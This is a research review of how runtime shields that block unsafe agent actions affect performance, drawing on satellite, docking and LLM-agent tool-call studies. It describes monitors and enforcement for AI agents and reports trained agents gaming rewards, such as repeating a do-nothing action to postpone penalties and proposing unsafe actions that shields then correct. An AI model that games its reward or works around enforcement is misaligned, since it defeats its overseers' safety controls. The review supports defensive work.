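# What hard runtime shields cost AI agents: the measured evidence

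## What a runtime shield does and how its cost is counted

A runtime shield is a component that checks each action an AI agent proposes before it takes effect, and blocks or changes any that would break a rule. Robotics researchers often call it a safety filter, spacecraft engineers call it run time assurance, and people who build language-model agents tend to call it a guardrail or runtime enforcement. The shield stops any forbidden action it recognises, even if the agent has learned badly or an attacker has tricked it.

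A shield may also stop harmless actions, force a longer route, or leave the agent unable to finish its task. How large these losses appear depends a good deal on what is measured and what the shielded agent is compared with.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. A delivery drone's actions are movements, while those of an assistant built on a language model are mostly tool calls, which are structured requests to search a database, send an email or run a command. The agent's policy is its learned way of choosing an action in each situation.

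Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After each action the environment returns a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a run. A drone might earn a large reward for a delivery, lose a little for every step and lose a lot for a crash. Researchers usually discount later rewards, so training aims to maximise the sum of γ^t · r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

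An agent of this kind learns that crashing is bad by crashing, and training does not fully solve the problem. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, that even an agent that makes the best decisions its knowledge permits may choose an unsafe action. A shield can therefore be used during training, after it, or both. For language-model agents, it is usually added after training.

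### From proposal to action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for learning agents, adapting a technique that Bloem and others had proposed two years earlier for conventional control software. The paper describes two places to put the shield. A post-posed shield comes after the agent. It checks each action the agent proposes against the rule set and the current state, lets safe actions through unchanged, and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The environment then carries out the resulting action and returns the reward. A preemptive shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. Both designs aim at what the paper calls "minimum interference", meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety.

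A useful shield has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay in any setting for at least three seconds. The shield they computed keeps the valve from opening once the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six more.

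To find such limits, the designer treats the task as a game against an environment that always makes the worst possible move. The computation starts with the states that break a rule, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does, until there are no more to add. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent among the remaining states. When absolute safety is impossible (a drone cannot rule out every gust of wind), the designer can instead count an action as safe if the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps stays below a chosen threshold, assuming the agent behaves as carefully as possible afterwards.

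Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on robots in small grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the water tank. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones and in most cases learned faster. These are toy settings with simple rules, so the result shows that a shield need not reduce performance but gives little evidence of how often one will.

### Hard enforcement and soft means

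A shield is a hard control because the agent's choices cannot change which actions the shield allows. Penalties in the reward and instructions in a prompt are soft controls because they only change what the agent is inclined to do. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes that a penalty can fail because the designer overlooked something when writing the reward, and that an agent with a correct reward may still behave unsafely in situations it never met in training.

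For language-model agents, the soft method is usually a written instruction. *From Alignment to Access Control*, a 2026 framework for enforcing rules on generative AI, calls this a "Pretty Please" request and treats it as helpful guidance, not enforcement. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic also distinguishes instructions, which shape what the model tries to do, from permission rules, which the surrounding program enforces. A rule that names a whole tool removes it from the model's view, while a narrower rule blocks only the matching calls, such as commands that delete files.

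A single framework can offer both hard and softer enforcement. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks the order and content of an agent's tool calls, can respond to a violation in several ways. It can halt the run, refuse the call and return an error so that the agent can correct itself, or log a warning and carry on. It can also refuse the call once with a warning, but execute it if the agent's very next call is identical, treating the repetition as a deliberate override. Only the responses that always keep the forbidden call from running are hard enforcement in the strict sense.

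### Three ways to correct an action

Krasowski and colleagues sort shields by how they affect the agent's choice. The function φ(s, a) equals 1 if the shield can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 if it cannot.

Action replacement executes the agent's action a when φ(s, a) = 1 and otherwise executes a substitute ψ(s). The substitute may be a random safe action or a fixed emergency manoeuvre such as braking, and it need not resemble the action it replaces.

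Action projection executes the nearest safe action, the a′ closest to a that satisfies φ(s, a′) = 1. This suits quantities such as thrust or steering angle, but it makes little sense for a choice between sending an email and deleting a file, because there is no natural distance between them.

Action masking removes unsafe options before the agent chooses. It sets the policy's probability π(a | s) to zero for every unsafe action a in state s, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one. The shield must therefore know the safe options in advance, which takes more computation than checking a single proposal. *MENTOR* (2026), a shield for tool-using language models, can mask the pieces of text from which the model would build an unsafe call. It can instead block the finished call and return advice, such as the name of a call that must come first. In the control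 benchmarks of Krasowski and colleagues, replacing unsafe actions did best on average.

A designer can combine any of these with an intervention penalty, a negative reward that the agent receives in training each time the shield steps in. Without the penalty, the agent may have no reason to avoid unsafe proposals. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that if the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the agent receives the reward for the safe action, proposing the unsafe action can become part of an optimal policy. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training with or without the penalty, because the penalty discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop making them.

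### Where the costs come from

Könighofer and colleagues name three drawbacks of shielding. First, a shield depends on a model of the environment, and its guarantee is only as good as that model. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but the drone can still hit a wall that its camera fails to recognise. Second, shielding may slow learning, because an agent that never enters risky states learns less about its task, and because overwriting an action can break the link between what the agent chose and the reward it got. Third, shielding takes computational effort. Existing methods can handle environments with billions of states, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that real applications may need far more.

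A shield that guarantees safety also blocks some safe actions, because it has to err on the side of caution and typically overestimates the range of states an action could lead to. Krasowski and colleagues state formally that the actions a shield can verify as safe are a subset of the actions that are safe. Such a shield never passes an unsafe action as long as its model holds.

### Five measures

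Five numbers describe most of a shield's cost. Here, "blocked" includes changed actions, and "result" means either average reward or the share of tasks completed.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Intervention rate | blocked actions ÷ all proposed actions |
| Harmless-block rate | blocked harmless actions ÷ all harmless actions |
| Harmless share of blocks | blocked harmless actions ÷ all blocked actions |
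| Performance gap | result without the shield − result with the shield |
| Reliance gap | result with the shield on − result with it off, for an agent that trained with the shield |

The intervention rate is the easiest measure to obtain because it is in the shield's log. Masking is an exception: the agent never proposes the forbidden action, so interventions can't be counted unless the experimenters record what it would have chosen. Both harmlessness measures are harder to obtain because someone has to establish which actions were harmless. In a simulation, experimenters can compute what would have happened, but in a deployed system a person usually has to read through cases.

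A performance gap below zero means that the agent did better with the shield. The gap also depends on how the experiment is designed. An experimenter can run one trained agent with and without the shield, which measures the effect of adding a shield to an existing system. Or the experimenter can train two agents, one with the shield and one without, and the gap then includes the effect of whatever the shielded agent learned to do in response to the shield. The reliance gap isolates part of that learning. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) test for reliance by running each trained agent with the shield on and off, and find that some agents come to depend on it.

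### The same shield, two different numbers

People easily confuse the harmless-block rate with the harmless share of blocks, but the two can differ widely. In an invented example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, and a shield stops 95% of the harmful ones and 3% of the harmless ones. In one case 1,000 of the actions are harmful, and in the other 100 are.

| | 1,000 harmful | 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|
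| Harmful actions blocked (95%) | 950 | 95 |
| Harmless actions blocked (3%) | 270 | 297 |
| All blocks | 1,220 | 392 |
| Intervention rate | 12.2% | 3.9% |
| Harmless share of blocks | 22% | 76% |

The shield is identical in both columns. Only the agent's behaviour differs, and with it the share of blocks that were mistakes goes from about a fifth to about three quarters. In general, if h is the harmful share of proposals, d the share of harmful actions that the shield stops and f the harmless-block rate, then

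intervention rate = h·d + (1 − h)·f

harmless share of blocks = (1 − h)·f ÷ (h·d + (1 − h)·f)

With these values, half of all blocks are mistakes when harmful actions make up about 3% of proposals, and below that level most blocks are mistakes. To bring the harmless share in the second column back down to 22%, the shield could block only 27 of the 9,900 harmless actions, a harmless-block rate of roughly 0.27% instead of 3%. As an agent learns to propose fewer harmful actions, the intervention rate falls, which looks like progress, but a growing share of the remaining interventions is unnecessary.

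Statisticians call neglecting h the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, twenty of them affected by two intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be as low as about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected the person in charge to have stopped paying attention by then.

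The same arithmetic applies to language-model agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for signs of an attacker's control in an agent's record of tool calls. One scored 0.879 on a measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above normal sessions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, this detector would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. These detectors review finished sessions and block nothing, so the figure is not an estimate of a shield's cost, but a blocking check with the same error rates would have the same problem with false alerts.

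Published tests tend to hide this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, and in the test sets that mixed harmless samples with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. On a test set with 45% attacks, the invented shield above would have a harmless share of under 4%. The harmless-block rate does not change with the proportion of attacks, but it does depend on which harmless actions the testers include, and borderline cases raise it.

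### Why an intervention is not yet a cost

The intervention rate does not measure how much an agent loses by having a shield, because many interventions cause no loss. Some block harmful actions, as the shield is meant to do. When the shield blocks a harmless action, the agent may have an equally good alternative. For example, a robot loses nothing if it has to pass a table on the left instead of the right.

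Some interventions even help with the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports on small programmed checks that inspect a language-model agent's tool calls before execution and block those that break the written rules. On a benchmark that judges the final state of the task, the checks raised both task success and safety.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers specify and enforce rules for LLM agents, finds that blocking single unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. An agent whose unsafe attempts are all blocked may never finish. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure in robotics called chattering, in which an agent unaware of its shield keeps proposing the same unsafe move, the shield keeps overriding it, and the system oscillates. The intervention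 rate needs to be reported with a performance measure because it does not distinguish a hundred useful corrections from one correction that the agent triggers a hundred times.

### The choice of baseline

A performance gap needs an unshielded result to compare with, and there are at least three reasonable candidates.

The obvious baseline for judging a shield is the same agent without one. But if a crash ends the run, an agent that crashes early loses all the reward it could still have earned, so almost any shield will look good by comparison. If crashes have no consequences in the simulation, the reckless agent keeps its speed, and the shield appears to reduce performance a lot. A fairer baseline may be an unshielded agent that has learned to be careful, for instance through a penalty for every violation in training. Hamilton and colleagues include such an agent in their experiments.

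An even stricter standard is the best agent that never breaks the rule. Oh and colleagues prove that, measured against this standard, a perfect shield causes no loss in performance in the long run. A perfect shield, as they define it, leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. Any policy that obeys the rule passes through the shield unchanged, so the best shielded result is at least as good as the best rule-abiding result. It can't be better, because every action that leaves the shield is safe.

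The proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe state, that the environment does not change over time, and that training gets arbitrarily close to the best policy. It also requires the perfect shield, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that an overly restrictive shield can hurt performance. They tested two approximate shields on two tasks with a simulated car. The final reward matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a shield by two standard methods, one of which ended a run at the first violation. With the stricter shield, the agent committed no violations during training.

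A drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows why the baseline matters. The drone has to deliver a package past some buildings, and in each cell of the map the wind has a 5% chance of displacing it. Without a shield, it learned the shortest and narrowest path, which carried a fairly high risk of hitting a building. A shield that allowed no risk sent it all the way around the buildings and lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from them, and it learned faster and got more reward than with no shield or the zero-risk shield.

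The zero-risk shield is costly compared with the risk-tolerant shields. But an agent told to take no risk would have to make much the same detour without a shield, so most of that cost probably comes from the rule against taking risks.

Experimenters can also bias a baseline unintentionally. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code, they found that some had let only the safe agents start from easier positions. Others had made the ordinary agents try to learn to recover from situations where recovery is impossible, such as a crash, or had tuned the new method's settings but left the baseline's at their defaults. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected these problems, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

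## Imaging satellites: the same shield on cautious and greedy agents

An unshielded satellite that drains its battery early takes no more pictures, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub (2025) encountered this problem and partly corrected for it in *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*. They tested the same four shields on three agents that differed in how carefully they managed power, which shows how much of the performance lost to a shield depends on the agent.

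### The satellite's task

The simulated satellite circles Earth at 500 km with a list of places to photograph. At each decision it picks one of 35 actions: photograph one of the next 32 targets on its path, send stored images to a ground station, turn its solar panels towards the Sun, or slow its reaction wheels. These wheels turn the satellite by changing speed, but outside forces gradually make them spin faster, and the satellite has to fire thrusters to slow them. A run ends if the battery empties or a wheel exceeds its maximum speed.

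An agent earns reward only for photographing targets. Each target gives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on its priority, and gives it only once. Slowing the wheels and charging earn no reward, so an agent has a reason to do them only if it has learned that a failed satellite stops earning reward.

The simulator models the satellite's motion, power and data storage in detail, and an attempted photograph can fail. But it gives the agent perfect readings of the satellite's state, which a real satellite would not have.

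### Three formal shields and a handmade one

All four shields use action replacement. They run a check every 60 seconds, even in the middle of a task, and override the agent if its current action looks unsafe.

Three of them come from Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*. A full description of a spacecraft can run to thousands of variables, too many for the safety computation, so Reed and colleagues kept only battery charge, wheel speed and the rate at which the satellite is turning. They divided the possible values into 100 states. For each state and action they ran 10,000 simulations with everything else randomised, and counted how often the satellite ended up in each other state. This gave them P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The three shields use these probabilities differently:

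- One-Step permits an action if the probability of landing in an unsafe state at the next step is below a threshold p.
- Two-Step also counts a state as unsafe if no action there passes the test. It repeats this until it finds no more such states, so a permitted action should lead to a state that still has a safe way out.
- Q-Optimal first computes V(s), the lowest probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state that any behaviour starting from s can achieve. It permits action a if the sum of P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) over all next states is below p.

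Reed and colleagues set p at 5% in their experiments. They note that the classic worst-case method, which tolerates no risk, never found a safe action for their spacecraft.

The fourth shield, called Handmade, is a pair of rules that experts wrote. If any wheel is above 70% of its maximum speed, the shield makes the satellite slow its wheels. If the satellite is in sunlight and its charge is below a threshold, the shield makes it charge, and this rule takes priority. The threshold is

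25% + expected use during the next eclipse − charge obtainable before the eclipse begins

The rule assumes that the satellite gains or loses a full battery charge per orbit. If the next eclipse lasts 35% of an orbit and begins in 20% of an orbit, the threshold is 25 + 35 − 20 = 40%. The formal shields don't have this information. But Handmade has no mathematical guarantee, and its designers expected it to fail in situations they had not foreseen.

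### Three policies

Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained all three policies without a shield, in runs of three orbits, and gave no penalty for failure.

The normal policy learned under the conditions it would later face. The cautious policy learned with a stronger outside force on the satellite, which speeds up the wheels and drains the battery faster. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub argue in *Improving Robustness of Autonomous Spacecraft Scheduling Using Curriculum Learning* that such harsh training gives an agent a stronger incentive to learn survival first. The greedy policy learned in a simulation with so much battery capacity and such high wheel limits that safety never mattered. It only takes photographs and sends them to the ground.

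Each test lasted 90 orbits, or about six days, which is thirty times as long as a training run but far shorter than a mission. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub ran fifty tests for each combination of policy, shield, number of targets (1,000 to 10,000) and target layout (spread evenly over the globe or clustered around large cities).

| Policy | Survived without shield | Survived with shield | Intervention rate, formal shields | Intervention rate, Handmade |
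|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49.8% | 99.67–100% | 5.6–6.0% | 1.5–1.6% |
| Cautious | 76.7% | 100% | under 3.7% | 0.75% |
| Greedy | 0% | 99.5–100% | 37.5–38.0% | 26.8% |

The same formal shields nearly eliminated failures for all three policies, but they intervened about ten times as often for the greedy policy as for the cautious one.

### How many interventions were necessary

The study reports neither harmlessness measure, but its figures allow a rough estimate. A photograph takes at most five minutes and an orbit at this height takes about 95, so a run of 90 orbits contains at least 1,700 actions. An intervention rate of 6% for the normal policy means at least 100 corrections per run, yet half of that policy's unshielded runs survived.

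The Handmade shield gives a second estimate of how many interventions were unnecessary. It kept almost as many satellites alive as the formal shields, so its intervention rate can serve as a rough upper limit on how much correction survival required. By that measure, about 30% of the formal shields' interventions were unnecessary for the greedy policy, around 70% for the normal policy and perhaps 80% for the cautious one. These shares are approximate because each correction changes the situations the satellite meets later, but they follow the base-rate pattern.

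The greedy agent's rate is high mostly because it never charges on its own, so the shield has to order all the charging the satellite needs beyond what its panels collect during other tasks.

Reed and colleagues suspect that the formal shields intervene so much more often than Handmade because their simplified model is too pessimistic. For example, it records how fast the wheels are spinning overall but not in which direction, so the shield has to allow for the worst orientation. The missing eclipse times probably contribute too, since a half-full battery is much less risky just after an eclipse than just before one.

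The extra interventions may have improved safety slightly. The percentages are consistent with 600 runs for each pairing of policy and shield, which would mean five failures in 1,800 runs with Handmade, two with Two-Step, one with Q-Optimal and none with One-Step. One-Step had no failures despite having the weakest theoretical guarantee, so the differences among the formal shields are probably due to chance. Handmade looks slightly worse than the others, but five failures are too few to tell by how much.

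Total reward was about the same under all four shields. Reward per orbit tended to be highest under Handmade, but cutting the normal policy's intervention rate by almost three quarters made no visible difference to its total reward.

### Lower reward per orbit, higher total reward

For the normal policy, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub found that unshielded satellites earned more reward per orbit survived, but shielded ones earned more in total. A shield tends to lower the reward per orbit because the satellite spends time charging instead of taking photographs, but a satellite that keeps working for 90 orbits has far longer to earn reward. The greedy policy is the extreme case, lasting 2.38 orbits on average without a shield and usually 90 with one. That is about 38 times as long, so the shielded satellite would earn more in total even if it earned only 3% as much per orbit.

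Part of the drop in reward per orbit comes from a shrinking supply of targets rather than from the shields. In the 2025 study, each run began with all its targets, and those the satellite photographed were not replaced. *Shielded training with action masking and action replacement*, a tutorial from Schaub's group, the AVS Lab, reports that available targets decreased significantly over time in 90-orbit tests. An unshielded satellite that fails early has worked only while targets were plentiful, whereas a shielded one's average also includes later orbits, when fewer targets remain. For later experiments, the group created 15,000 targets, showed the satellite between 100 and 3,000 at a time, and revealed a hidden one after each successful photograph.

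To separate the shield's effect on reward from its effect on survival, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub repeated the comparison using only runs that lasted all 90 orbits. In these runs, unshielded satellites using the normal policy collected about as much total reward as shielded ones, and the lines on the graphs overlap. The shielded satellites' apparent gain in reward therefore came almost entirely from survival. The result also suggests that the shields reduced this policy's reward very little.

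### Does survival bias the comparison?

Nearly all the shielded runs lasted 90 orbits, but only half the unshielded ones did, and those survivors may not be typical of unshielded runs. Perhaps they had fewer valuable targets in view when the battery was low, so the agent had less to gain by putting off charging.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let a be the average total that the shielded agent earns in cases where the unshielded agent would have survived, and b its average in cases where the unshielded agent would have failed. The average over all shielded runs is then about 0.498a + 0.502b. If the unshielded survivors earned the same amount, as the graphs suggest, the shield's true cost in the cases where the agent would have survived anyway is

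(0.498a + 0.502b) − a = 0.502 · (b − a)

If the two kinds of case offered equal reward, the shield had no effect on reward. If the cases that led to failure offered 10% more, the shield lowered reward by about 5%, which the comparison doesn't show; if they offered 10% less, the shield raised reward by about 5%. The failure cases seem more likely to have offered more reward than less, since an agent that delays charging so it can take photographs is most at risk where there are many good photographs to take.

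The bias is therefore probably modest, but noise could hide a small drop in performance from the shield. With fifty runs per combination and half of them failing, each point for the unshielded survivors is based on about 25 runs. Running identical cases with and without the shield and comparing each pair would remove most of the selection problem.

A bigger limitation is that the survivors-only comparison cannot be made for the greedy policy, which the shields corrected most, because none of its unshielded runs survived.

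### Charging at the wrong moment

Comparing the earnings of all three policies under the same shield shows how much frequent correction reduces them. With 1,000 or 2,000 targets, the greedy policy earned more than the other two under the Handmade, One-Step and Two-Step shields. With more targets it fell behind, especially where targets clustered around cities.

Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's explanation is timing. The normal and cautious policies learned to charge and slow their wheels when there was little to photograph. The greedy policy charges only when the shield forces it to, which may happen as the satellite passes over a dense group of targets. The shield takes no account of targets, so it cannot wait two minutes for a better moment or charge early because a large city is coming up.

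When targets are sparse, a forced charge seldom interrupts anything valuable, and a missed target stays on the list for a later pass. This may be why the shield could replace 37% of actions in the easier tests with almost no loss. Losses appear only when the agent has something better to do at the moment the shield overrides it.

Reed and colleagues found the same contrast in a different task. Their satellite had three orbits, or 90 actions, to photograph targets five times while alternating between two camera modes. The safety rule required a battery charge of at least 20% and wheel speeds of at most 80% of the maximum. They trained one policy with a reward for the task alone and another with a reward for both task and safety. They also trained versions of each with the shield already in place. The figures below come from 1,000 simulations per row and use the One-Step shield. The other two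 shields gave similar results.

| Reward in training | Shield in training | Shield in test | Completed task | Broke safety rule | Corrections per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | – |
| Task only | No | Yes | 79.2% | 0.4% | 13.6 |
| Task and safety | No | No | 90.9% | 11.7% | – |
| Task and safety | No | Yes | 85.9% | 0.6% | 3.7 |
| Task only | Yes | Yes | 64.8% | 0.8% | 44.0 |
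| Task and safety | Yes | Yes | 74.9% | 0.6% | 48.6 |

Adding the shield after training lowered task success by 13.5 percentage points for the task-only policy and 5 for the safety-trained policy. These three-orbit drops are easier to interpret than the totals over 90 orbits because few satellites failed outright in three orbits, even without a shield. But the unshielded success rates include runs that broke the safety rule. More than half of the task-only policy's unshielded runs did, so some of its 13.5-point drop comes from having to obey the rule at all.

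### Training with the shield or without it

Based on the last two rows of the table, Reed and colleagues recommended training without a shield, on a reward that includes safety, and adding the shield afterwards. Policies trained with the shield completed fewer tasks, and the shield replaced about half of their actions even in successful runs. These policies had come to rely on the shield's corrections, which also affects how an agent behaves once the shield is removed. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub followed this advice in 2025, so none of their three policies trained with a shield.

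Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Safety and Performance Considerations in Shielded Autonomous Spacecraft Tasking*, a journal article from August. They compared several ways of training and found that action replacement with an intervention penalty led to more total reward and fewer interventions in testing. They also report, as the earlier work did, that shielded agents did about as well as the best unshielded ones and that policies trained with safety in mind outperformed those trained without it.

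The penalty for shield corrections is the most likely reason the studies disagree. Reed and colleagues did not penalize corrections, so their agents kept the incentive that Alshiekh and colleagues had described, to propose unsafe actions. In the AVS Lab tutorial that accompanies both later studies, the learner credits the agent's original proposal with the reward from the replacement action, but the designer can subtract a penalty for each correction. The tutorial's example subtracts 0.1, and a photograph earns at most 1, so the penalty is noticeable but does not outweigh the task.

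The amount of training may matter too. Reed and colleagues trained small networks, with two layers of ten units each, for 460,000 steps. According to the AVS Lab's code, its later training originally ran for 20 million steps. If a shield slows learning at first, a short training run would make shielded training look worse than it is. Reed and colleagues' task also required a fixed sequence of photographs, while the later work rewarded each photograph separately.

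The two results are compatible because Reed and colleagues never tested a penalty. Their evidence counts against training with a shield that corrects the agent without penalizing it. Repeating their experiment with and without a penalty, changing nothing else, would show whether the penalty alone explains the difference.

### A scheduler in use on a real mission

All of these results come from simulations. The closest real-world case is the Carruthers Geocorona Observatory, a NASA spacecraft that photographs the outermost part of Earth's atmosphere. A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning has been the mission's default since launch. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* (2026) describes how the scheduler uses action masking to enforce limits such as the permitted angle to the Sun and recharging time. The mask applies only while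 the schedule is being drawn up and does not check commands on board as the spacecraft carries them out.

The mission provides no measurement of a performance gap. Most possible sequences of activities break some limit, so an unmasked scheduler would spend much of its training looking for any valid schedule. The designers included an action that does nothing for 30 seconds so that the mask always left at least one option. When the reward consisted only of penalties, the agent adapted by learning to choose this action over and over, because that put off the next penalty for as long as possible. The designers then added a small penalty for doing nothing.

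## Spacecraft docking: do agents come to depend on the shield?

The satellites that Reed and colleagues trained with a shield and no penalty came to rely on the shield's corrections. Such an agent may do badly without the shield, which won't always be available. The shield may need more computing time or better sensor readings than a robot has, or it may fail.

Research on this question began with an ablation study by Hamilton and colleagues, a type of experiment that removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes. The team trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, and tested every agent with the shield on and off. Each of the ten agents had a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. The team ran each trained agent 100 times, so every average below covers 1,000 runs.

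### A speed limit that hurried agents want to break

The simplest of the three simulated tasks is to keep a pendulum within one radian (about 57°) of upright for 200 steps. In the other two, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. Arriving faster counts as a crash. One version is in two dimensions and the other in three.

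The docking shields enforce a speed limit that tightens as the craft approaches:

speed ≤ 0.2 m/s + 0.00205 · distance

with the distance in metres. The limit is about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres and 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. Since 0.24 m/s is still too fast to dock, the agent has to do the final braking itself.

Discounting gives the agent a reason to speed. A successful docking earns 1 point, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9886. At the start, a docking 200 steps away is worth about 0.10, and one 700 steps away about 0.0003. Agents that stayed within the speed limit typically took around 700 steps.

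Hamilton and colleagues used two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) improves the policy in small steps, using only actions the current policy has just chosen. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from a store of past experience and gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions.

### Switching to a backup, or correcting as little as possible

The first kind of shield, called simplex, hands control to a backup controller when the agent is about to leave the safe set:

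u_act(s) = u_NN if the predicted next state lies in S_h, and u_b(s) otherwise

Here u_NN is the action that the agent's neural network proposes in state s, u_b is the backup controller's action, and S_h is the set of states from which the craft can still obey the rules. This is a form of action replacement.

The second kind, an active set-invariance filter, is a form of action projection. It makes the smallest correction that satisfies a set of barrier constraints:

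u_act(s) = the action u that minimises ‖u_NN − u‖, subject to BC_i(s, u) ≥ 0 for every i

A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and a barrier constraint limits how fast h may fall. A common form of the constraint is ḣ + αh ≥ 0, where ḣ is the rate of change of h. If h is a robot's distance from a wall and α is 3 per second, the robot may approach at up to 3 m/s when it is a metre away, but only 0.3 m/s when it is ten centimetres away.

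Both kinds of shield can be explicit or implicit. An explicit shield uses a formula for the safe set that the designer worked out beforehand. An implicit shield simulates the backup controller from the next state onwards and checks that it would keep every rule. For the pendulum, the backup controller pushes back in proportion to the tilt, and the implicit shield simulates up to 100 steps.

### Five ways to train

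- No shield: the agent learns from the task reward alone.
- Violation penalty: there is still no shield, but the agent loses reward whenever it breaks a rule.
- Shield alone: the shield corrects the agent, and the learning algorithm credits the agent's original proposal with whatever the corrected action earned.
- Shield with intervention penalty: as above, but each correction costs the agent a little reward.
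- Shield with corrected actions: the learning algorithm records the action that the shield executed as if the agent had chosen it.

The table gives PPO's docking results with the implicit switching shield. The last column shows the number of steps on which the agent broke the speed limit.

| Task | Training | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off | Violations per run, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
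| 2D | No shield | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| 2D | Violation penalty | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| 2D | Shield alone | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| 2D | Shield with intervention penalty | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| 2D | Shield with corrected actions | 2% | 0% | 90 |
| 3D | No shield | 35% | 27% | 149 |
| 3D | Violation penalty | 81% | 79% | 1 |
| 3D | Shield alone | 50% | 44% | 152 |
| 3D | Shield with intervention penalty | 89% | 92% | 1 |
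| 3D | Shield with corrected actions | 3% | 0% | 15 |

Agents trained in 2D with the shield alone have a reliance gap of 58 percentage points. Adding the intervention penalty cuts the gap to 27 points. In 3D, agents trained with the penalty do slightly better without the shield than with it.

In the pendulum task, agents trained with the shield alone or with an intervention penalty earned about 988 of a possible 1,000 points whether the shield was on or off. The shield never intervened in those tests, so switching it off could hardly change anything. The pendulum's ordinary reward already favours staying upright, which the rule also requires. Only the corrected-action agents relied on the shield there. Without it, their average reward fell from 851 to 307, and they left the permitted range after about 65 steps.

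Recording corrected actions probably fails with PPO because the algorithm is designed to learn from actions chosen by its own policy. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the shield's constant corrections kept these agents from exploring. In docking, the shield overrode them at nearly every step in most of the tests.

### How much of the gap is learned reliance?

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its reward and success drop significantly when the shield is turned off, and they write that this can happen only to agents trained with a shield. Their own 2D docking results complicate this, because agents that had never trained with the shield also did 47 points better with it on. These agents can't have learned to rely on the shield; it helped them by slowing them down enough to dock.

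A better comparison is between agents from different set-ups, all tested without a shield. The 88 set-ups include four batches of 2D agents trained without a shield or a penalty, one for each shield design. Averaged over the four batches, these agents docked in 33% of runs. Agents trained with the implicit switching shield alone docked in 34%, so training with that shield did not make them worse at docking unaided. They also did not learn to respect the speed limit, because the reward gave them no incentive to.

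The same four batches show how much results can vary by chance. Their training should have been identical, yet their unshielded success rates were 20%, 27%, 37% and 47%. The four batches with a violation penalty ranged from 68% to 93%, and the table shows the highest. Differences of about 20 points between set-ups may therefore be due to chance, even with ten agents each. Comparing results with the shield on and off is more reliable because it tests the same agents twice.

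Hamilton and colleagues conclude that whether an agent becomes dependent on the shield depends on the random seed. They cite the larger spread of results in the affected set-ups. For success rates, this is weak evidence. Any yes-or-no result with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which matches the figures they give, so the spread would look the same if all ten agents were equally dependent. Success rates for each agent would show whether some had not become dependent.

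Docking success can also hide reliance on the shield. 2D agents trained with the explicit switching shield alone docked in 85% of runs with it on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke the speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps. Agents trained with an intervention penalty docked about as often and broke the limit about once per run.

### A penalty a hundred times smaller

In the docking experiments, the penalty for breaking the speed limit was at least 0.1 points per step, while the penalty for an intervention was only 0.001 points. In 2D, the agents with an intervention penalty triggered the implicit switching shield 108 times per run and lost a total of about 0.11 points, which is small compared with the 1 point for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

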